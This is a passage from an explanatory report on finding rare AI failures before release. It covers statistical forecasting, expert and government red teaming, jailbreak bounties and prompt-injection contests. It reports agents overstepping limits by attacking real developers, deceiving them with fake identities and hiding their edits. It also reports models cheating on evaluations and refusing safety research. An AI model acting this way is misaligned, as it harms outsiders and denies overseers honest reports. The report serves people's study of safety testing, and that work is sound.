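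Angell and colleagues made their substitutes by "steering". They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to its activity as it wrote. Too much steering makes the substitute write things the original never would, which makes the weights useless. They therefore blended the steered model with the original, or had the steered model write only the opening words, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but most outside testers don't.

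Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, achieved a larger reduction in the number of answers needed, on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They created a series of blends between the model and a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. As the blends approached the original, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell along a roughly straight line. They could therefore measure the rate in blends that often gave harmful answers and extend the line to estimate the original's rate. This method could distinguish prompts that would eventually draw a harmful answer from those that wouldn't in 100,000 tries, using up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling. The straight line is only an observed pattern, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

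These savings apply to sampling answers to a prompt, and finding a prompt that triggers the failure is a separate problem. In 2024, ARC, the Alignment Research Center, applied importance sampling to prompts, using very small models and single-word outputs that occurred on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. It worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity. But ARC also explains that it must fail if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse). No feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen output, even though the output's probability is easy to calculate. Testers searching through prompts would similarly be unable to find a failure that only a secret phrase triggers.

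### Forecasting from the worst results in a small test

A test can be informative even if nothing fails, provided that the developer measures how close each prompt came. Researchers at Anthropic built a forecasting method on this idea. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving away the key ingredient of a chemical weapon, and collect *m* test queries that might bring it about.
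2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour. For one exact sentence, the model's own word probabilities give this number directly, even when it is far too small to see by sampling. For a looser behaviour, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk and spreads out the extremes.
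4. Take the highest scores, usually the top ten, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through them.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed. That is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries after release.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods, is the reason to expect a straight line. In big samples from many distributions, the largest values tend toward one of three general shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that appears as a straight line on this kind of plot.

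Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻¹⁰. Along the line through these two points, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10⁻⁵ for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, about 0.3% for the riskiest of 100,000, and about 6% for the riskiest of a million. A developer who only counted failures among the 1,000 would almost certainly have found none and had no warning of later ones.

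Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 pieces of information about dangerous biological and chemical substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. That margin is wide but tolerable when the probabilities range from near certainty to less than 10⁻³⁰.

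In a more realistic version, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a particular keyword. The forecast gave warning in 75% of the important cases, where no test query succeeded more than half the time but some query in the larger set did. The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The team wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards power-seeking answers on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

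They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would show the behaviour. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour, because the small risks add up over many queries.

The results suggest that a developer could learn something from a preview with a few thousand varied prompts about failures too rare to occur in it. It is less certain how far ahead the forecast can reach. The largest gap the team tested was about a thousandfold, and they expect that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to 10 billion spans seven orders of magnitude, and the effect of any error in the line's slope grows with each one.

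The experiments also varied only the number of queries, not the mix of queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small beta test. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model, follows the same reasoning. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test was easy. They randomly divided reworded versions of the same questions into a smaller set and a larger one, so almost every question in the larger set also had a version in the smaller set.

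### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) break the forecast's error into parts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* to work out what happens if the dangerous prompts are of a kind that the test doesn't contain.

One part of the forecast's error is luck in which prompts the test includes. It usually makes the forecast slightly too high, because the method treats the worst test results as a little less rare than they are on average and so draws the line too steeply. Another part comes from the shape of the tail, which may curve up or down where the method assumes a straight line. The last part appears when the public sends a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that evidently describes the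 same project, calls the usual overestimate the "safety-favorable direction". But a developer can't rely on the overestimate as a safety margin, because it disappears in the cases where the danger is greatest.

Schwarzer and Niekum showed how a small test can miss a rare failure by building a game in which prompts are used to extract a secret password from a small model. Most of the prompts are moderately persuasive, but 0.32% contain text optimised by computer to break the model's defences. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these. A larger set of 891 prompts, which represents public use, usually includes at least one, and its worst result is then much worse than the test suggested.

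They found the same error with real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050, a set only about eight times as large, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

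Their remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to predict. In the password game, training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a form of training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Training also required many examples of the rare prompts, so it can't protect against kinds of prompt the developer hasn't thought of. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's results on common prompts carry little information about its results on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed.

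This makes a varied test more valuable than a large one. If prompts in Amharic make up one in 5,000 of a service's traffic, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. Adding 50 Amharic prompts would take little work and close that gap, but testers have to think of it first.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Importance sampling and tail forecasts both require the developer to name the failure in advance. Another method estimates how much the developer has yet to see, without identifying what it is. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet caught.

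Testers who have recorded *N* failures and sorted them into types can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate is *f*₁/*N*, where *f*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose testers have recorded 20 failures: nine needless refusals, five invented citations, two wrong doses, and one each of a reply in the wrong language, a leaked system prompt, a deleted file and an insult. Four types have occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 4/20, or 20%. This is because, if we set aside one of the 20 at random, the other 19 will include another of its type unless we picked one of the four that occurred once.

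The other 80% is an estimate of how much of the failure traffic belongs to types the testers have already found. If their conversations were a random sample of public use, it would also estimate the share of public failure types they had recovered, with each type weighted by how often it occurs. The estimate wouldn't show whether the missing 20% is one fairly common type or thousands of very rare ones, or whether any of them is dangerous.

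But testers' conversations are rarely a random sample of public use. If all the testers are English-speaking engineers, a low estimate means they have found nearly all the failures such engineers tend to run into. Estimates based on the overlap between two teams' findings have a similar weakness when the teams think alike.

The estimate also depends on how the developer counts failures. If the two wrong doses involved different drugs and the developer counts each drug as a separate type, six types have occurred once and the estimate rises to 30%. If instead a tester posts the leaked system prompt in a shared channel and three colleagues reproduce it, that type has no longer occurred only once, and the estimate falls to 3/23, or 13%. Nobody has explored anything new in that case, so the developer should count only the original report.

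## What do contracted experts and government testers find?

Testers need far fewer prompts to find failures if they can guess which prompts are dangerous, so developers recruit people with relevant professional experience. For example, scientists tested OpenAI's o1 models on planning biology experiments and on laboratory safety. Government institutes also test models, often with the safeguards switched off.

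### How a campaign runs

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organises an external red teaming campaign. Staff first list possible dangers, based on early test results, past trouble with the company's policies and the uses they expect. Ideally each danger comes with a question for testers to pursue, such as whether the model has become overconfident about medicine. OpenAI then recruits individuals, academic groups or specialist firms and decides which version of the model they will get.

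OpenAI's instructions to testers depend on what it wants to learn. Testers looking for new risks can often explore as they choose, while those checking a known danger may get a specific area to test, a hypothetical attacker to consider and a format for their results. The interface also affects what they find. With API access, a tester can use a program to send prompts automatically. The consumer product comes closest to what users will experience. A dedicated testing platform can show several answers side by side, but it may steer testers into narrower tasks. Testers record each prompt and response, the kind of problem, how serious they think it is and why.

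OpenAI's staff then have to decide whether each finding counts as a failure. If no existing policy covers it, they can write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some findings into automated tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI started with the testers' prompts, had GPT-4 write more, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused the bad ones or rewrote them adequately.

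Automated tests generated from the testers' prompts make a small team's work much more useful, because OpenAI can easily rerun them on every later version. But the generated prompts resemble the originals, so the tests will tend to miss whatever the testers missed.

OpenAI itself lists other limits. Red-teaming campaigns take a lot of time and money, and developers keep changing models after the testers have finished. Reading harmful material for days can distress testers. A written record of a successful attack could help criminals if it leaked, and early access gives testers with other research or business interests a head start. The shortage of expertise is the limit most likely to get worse, because as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

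### What testers can do that the public cannot

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers let it turn off their safeguard classifiers. With the classifiers on, an attack could fail because the model lacks the skill or because a classifier blocked it. Turning them off lets testers distinguish these causes and see what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

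One of UK AISI's main tools is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 stages and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it without help in two of ten attempts. At that time, no model had completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

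These samples are small. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would produce a gap as wide as two successes against six about one time in ten. Ten failed attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. But one success proves that a model can do the whole task, which is often what a developer or government most needs to know.

Public release would be a poor way to learn whether an AI can take over company networks, because ordinary users don't try to do this and criminals who succeed keep quiet about their tools. Much of what government testers learn therefore adds little to the share of failures found through public release that testers could also find.

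UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications, shows how varied the testing has become. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models in offensive cyber skills. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also tested the monitors that AI companies use internally, which the public cannot access.

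*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but some models frequently refused to do the research. A developer's own staff would soon have discovered the refusals by using the models. Ruling out sabotage through ordinary use is harder, because a competent saboteur would try not to be noticed.

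### The test that reached outsiders

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute then found that in ten of those runs, an agent had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

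In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

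The agent did all this to solve the challenge UK AISI had set. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits, but it also overstepped those limits in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. UK AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

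Under these conditions, Mythos 5 failed this way in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the failure at least once, but the actual runs weren't fully independent because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%.

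It is uncertain whether broad release would have revealed the same failure. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation and gave the public a related model, Fable 5, with built-in classifiers. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The incident supports the claim that specialists can find serious failures before the public encounters them. But it also undermines the usual reason for preferring specialists, which is that their tests expose nobody else to harm. Even when access to a model is limited, an agent with an internet connection can reach people who never agreed to take part.

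Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find a failure that its own scan had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic noticed that set only after it began gathering transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR, and before METR had read any of them. Anthropic also searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as severe.

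### Replaying the incident

UK AISI followed up with an investigation that no member of the public could have carried out (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers could read the model's full written reasoning and restart its work from the middle. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access.

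With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. A red team that only asked the model questions would have got mostly reassuring answers.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the replays where the model attacked. Mythos 5 often argued from weak evidence that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such tools.

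Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. In its October assessment, it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed this incident and the company's own on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that earlier system cards had described both faults. If so, the July tests mainly showed how far known tendencies could go.

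The newest Anthropic model in the replays, Opus 5.5, never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

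They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5's reasoning also described the setting that way when its targets were real. But the advice helps only when a model misbehaves. If a model recognises the test and behaves well, the evaluator learns little about what it would do elsewhere.

### Time, access and secrecy

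Most outside tests are short compared with the months over which some users came to harm. Even on technical tasks, limits on effort can hide what a model can do. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve. Results also go out of date quickly. Those for the "Cooling Tower" task did when a newer version of a model already under test solved it.

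Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI chooses its contracted experts, sets their first priorities and decides what to publish about their work. Ahmad and colleagues reasonably say that outside testers strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest, and that they should be paid fairly. But a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften criticism. The government funds UK AISI, so it doesn't have this problem, but it needs developers' permission to use unreleased models and turn off their classifiers. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has still published embarrassing findings about both companies, though outsiders can't tell what it has agreed to leave out.

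Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report of a successful attack can serve as instructions for another. For the Mythos 5 investigation, UK AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation analyse the full transcripts and a larger group see redacted ones. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, and Anthropic planned to have METR independently review Anthropic's own incidents. All these arrangements followed incidents, so they are weak evidence of what outsiders can see in routine testing.

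Critics have also complained for years that developers don't define what red teaming is supposed to establish. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in a 2024 survey that the purpose of such exercises was often vague. A developer can truthfully announce that experts tested a model without revealing which version they had, for how long, or what result would have delayed the launch. Later that year, Ahmad and colleagues accepted that red teaming is not a complete solution and called for thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

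### Who acts on the findings

In the clearest recent case of test results stopping a release, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The tests were internal, and the model did worse than its predecessor on two of them, which covered staying within authorised limits and reporting its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

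The decision is good evidence that testing before release can find failures serious enough to stop a launch, but it is no evidence that outsiders were needed to find them.

On the same day, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor. The institute had tested that model before its public release, this time entirely in simulation. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. OpenAI had already released the model when UK AISI published these results. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

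The released version of GPT-6 Astra has classifiers meant to block such attacks, and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so OpenAI didn't necessarily ignore a warning. Robert Kirk, who leads UK AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes Kirk's remark and credits OpenAI for holding back the later model, but objects that a private company made the decision alone. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation, and Jackson expects that less cautious competitors would have launched.

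## What do bug bounties and public contests add?

Bug bounties and public red-teaming events can reach people a developer has never heard of and so couldn't have contracted. It's hard to tell how much these people add, because developers seldom run the same test with both invited testers and the public. Anthropic came closest with its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It paid invited testers to attack an early version, then put a demo online for anyone to try.

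### Anthropic's invited bounty and open demo

Both groups were looking for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer a fixed set of questions about weapons. For the invited bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them took an active part. An automatic grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine contained passing answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

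*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post about the same research, reports that nobody passed all eight levels of the demo in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

| | Invited bounty | Open demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
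| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Grading | One retry, for most of the programme | Automatic, with quick feedback |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The crowd in the demo attacked a different system from the one the invited testers faced in the bounty, so its success does not necessarily show that the testers had missed something. The bounty prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to release and left attackers few openings. Anthropic then reworked the classifiers until they raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demo evidently used this later generation.

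Demo entrants could also check an answer quickly and adjust their attack. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weakness. Bounty testers earned more for each extra question, but demo entrants had no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered money to the first people to succeed.

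Chance alone could explain why the universal jailbreak turned up in the demo. The demo accounted for 44% of the roughly 8,400 hours spent on the two tests, so if both systems had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of appearing there. By the rule of three, finding none in the other test's 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every 1,600 hours. At that rate, the demo would have produced about two. These calculations treat all hours as alike, but one person may spend a week on a single idea.

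The four entrants who passed every level seem to be stronger evidence, although HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of them used several separate jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic scored each bounty report by itself.

The demo shows that a clean result can depend on when the test stops. If Anthropic had ended it after five days, nobody would have beaten the system. The demo also shows that this jailbreak could be found without a public launch. Anthropic ran it to improve the classifiers before putting them into its products, and participants came to attack a test version.

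### Later bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's later bounties suggest that the choice of system mattered more than who was invited to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs. It counts an attack as a serious break if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

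| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

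Bounty testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal jailbreaks in the first row. So they could find universal jailbreaks once they had a less obstructive system to attack.

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, testers found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find. That is encouraging but uncertain, because the count is so small. If this system had been as weak as the one in the first row, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious break. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. The lower pay may have discouraged people from reporting partial breaks.

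In the bounty in the third row, testers had found no universal jailbreak after 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a winner in a bounty may therefore reflect the testers' limited time and equipment as much as the strength of the defence.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. When that programme ended, Anthropic moved the testers on to Claude Opus 4. It also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums, so it evidently expected some to appear publicly despite the bounty.

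OpenAI has used bounties partly to check models after launch, as in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biosafety questions with one prompt, and required testers to keep everything they found secret. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. None of these announcements includes results, so they give outsiders no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

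### Contests open to anyone

Public contests have produced far more published data. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks, from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a US law. Contestants had 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the judges accepted 2,702. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. Ordinary users run into most of these failures without trying, so a contest like this can find some of what release would reveal, though it seldom finds anything that would surprise a developer.

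The company Gray Swan has since run much larger contests that target AI agents. In March and April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers, it offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, some of them unreleased. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and contestants repeatedly made every model break its rules.

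A second contest, with $40,000 in prizes, tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so a real attacker trying the same thing could expect a lower success rate per attempt.

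Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. Many were variations on a few ideas, so the total is a poor guide to how many distinct weaknesses remain. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

A few people also did much of the most valuable work. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single contestant. This is probably the best argument for open entry. If skill is this concentrated, a developer needs only a handful of testers, but it may not be able to identify them until hundreds have tried. It can then invite those few to test the next model in private.

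Developers can also learn from attacks on their competitors' models. The researchers took the 44 attacks in their collection that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked against weak models rarely worked against strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks, because contestants, unlike a fixed list of prompts, can adapt to a defence.

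Gray Swan has repeated the prompt injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by several developers, in which people attack agents inside the software that customers use. The bounty should expose some failures that don't appear in a simulated workplace, such as those caused by how a product's parts fit together.

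### What prizes and rules select for

Organisers have to say in advance what wins a prize, and judges have to be able to check it quickly. Both requirements narrow what contestants look for. In Anthropic's first bounty, for example, nobody could earn money by reporting the prototype's most obvious fault, which was that it refused so many ordinary requests. If it had refused every request, nobody would have won a prize. Anthropic measured the refusals separately, on real traffic from its users.

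Participants also try to meet the judging criteria, even when this doesn't serve the purpose of the testing. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring bounty reports mostly exploited the grader, which gave credit to answers that were long or only loosely related to the dangerous question. Anthropic paid testers once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek more detailed answers. A prize for the first success also discourages further testing, because the second person to find a way in may get nothing. In the 2025 agent contest, some prizes depended on the number of breaks, which rewarded reusing one trick in as many places as possible.

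Testers can also find faults that a bounty's rules don't cover. One bounty report to Anthropic seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. A programming error in the software around it had let a short stretch of text through after the classifier flagged it.

DEF CON contestants chose some tasks far more often than others. They had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The task of extracting a hidden credit card number, which a contestant either gets or doesn't, drew 2,350 conversations. The least popular task, "overcorrection", drew 191. It required showing that a model treated a minority and a majority group inconsistently because it overcompensated for bias. Points don't seem to explain the pattern. KQED reports that showing bias against a group was worth 50 points and eliciting a false claim about a political figure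 was worth 20, yet the two tasks drew similar numbers of conversations, 773 and 741.

Six months later, Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people because of a related kind of overcorrection. The DEF CON contest couldn't have caught that fault because its models produced text. But the organisers had included a category for overcorrection, which contestants mostly ignored.

Prizes work worst for harms that develop slowly. The average DEF CON conversation had 9.4 messages, while people who came to harm while using ChatGPT had often talked to it for weeks or months. A contestant can't demonstrate a growing dependence in a 50-minute session, and no responsible organiser would pay someone to develop one. Even with a complete record of the conversations, judges couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot had caused the harm. Contestants could have demonstrated GPT-4o's flattery more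 easily, but only if an organiser had thought to offer a prize for it.

### The case for lay contestants

Organisers reply that breaking models is only part of the purpose. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that in-house teams tend to look for harms their employer has already defined, and may not be varied enough to notice others. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that members of the public with no training in attacks may use a system in ways experts wouldn't consider, especially in other languages and cultures. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds the civic aim of helping people understand how these systems fail and putting their communities' concerns first, which a contest can do without finding anything new.

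Some organisers have changed the rules to suit these aims. At DEF CON in 2024, they asked contestants for flaws that the model's documentation didn't cover, instead of one-off prompts that got past its safeguards, according to a winner's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In Singapore's challenge late that year, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025)). A preset topic limits a contest less when organisers choose one that developers tend to neglect.

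The best evidence for the value of lay testers may be a little-noticed finding from DEF CON 2023. In a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers report that contestants who spoke with authority could get models to agree with false statements. They warn that innocent users might do the same by accident, because people naturally tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions. This is a fair description of sycophancy, a year before the GPT-4o update. But the organisers analysed the conversations without the developers' names attached, so they identified a weakness of chatbots in general without tying it to a particular company that could fix it.

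The US standards agency NIST came closest to testing ordinary use in the 2024 pilot of its ARIA programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: a meal planner, a travel adviser and a television guide meant to avoid spoilers. Any adult living in the United States could join the red team, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference, a kind of recruitment that open entry makes possible. They don't say how many of the failures in either exercise were new to the developers.

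ARIA also included field testing, in which people used the applications normally while assessors looked for good and bad effects. NIST designed this part to show what people encounter, how often it affects them and whom it affects, which a count of successful attacks can't show. Field testing removes the incentive to chase prizes, but NIST still chose the three scenarios. Participants therefore had no reason to try unrelated uses, such as asking the meal planner for advice about a divorce, as some members of the public eventually would.

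## What do vetted partners find when a model is released only to them?

Vetted partners, who are not paid to break the model, get early access for some other purpose, and what they find depends heavily on that purpose.

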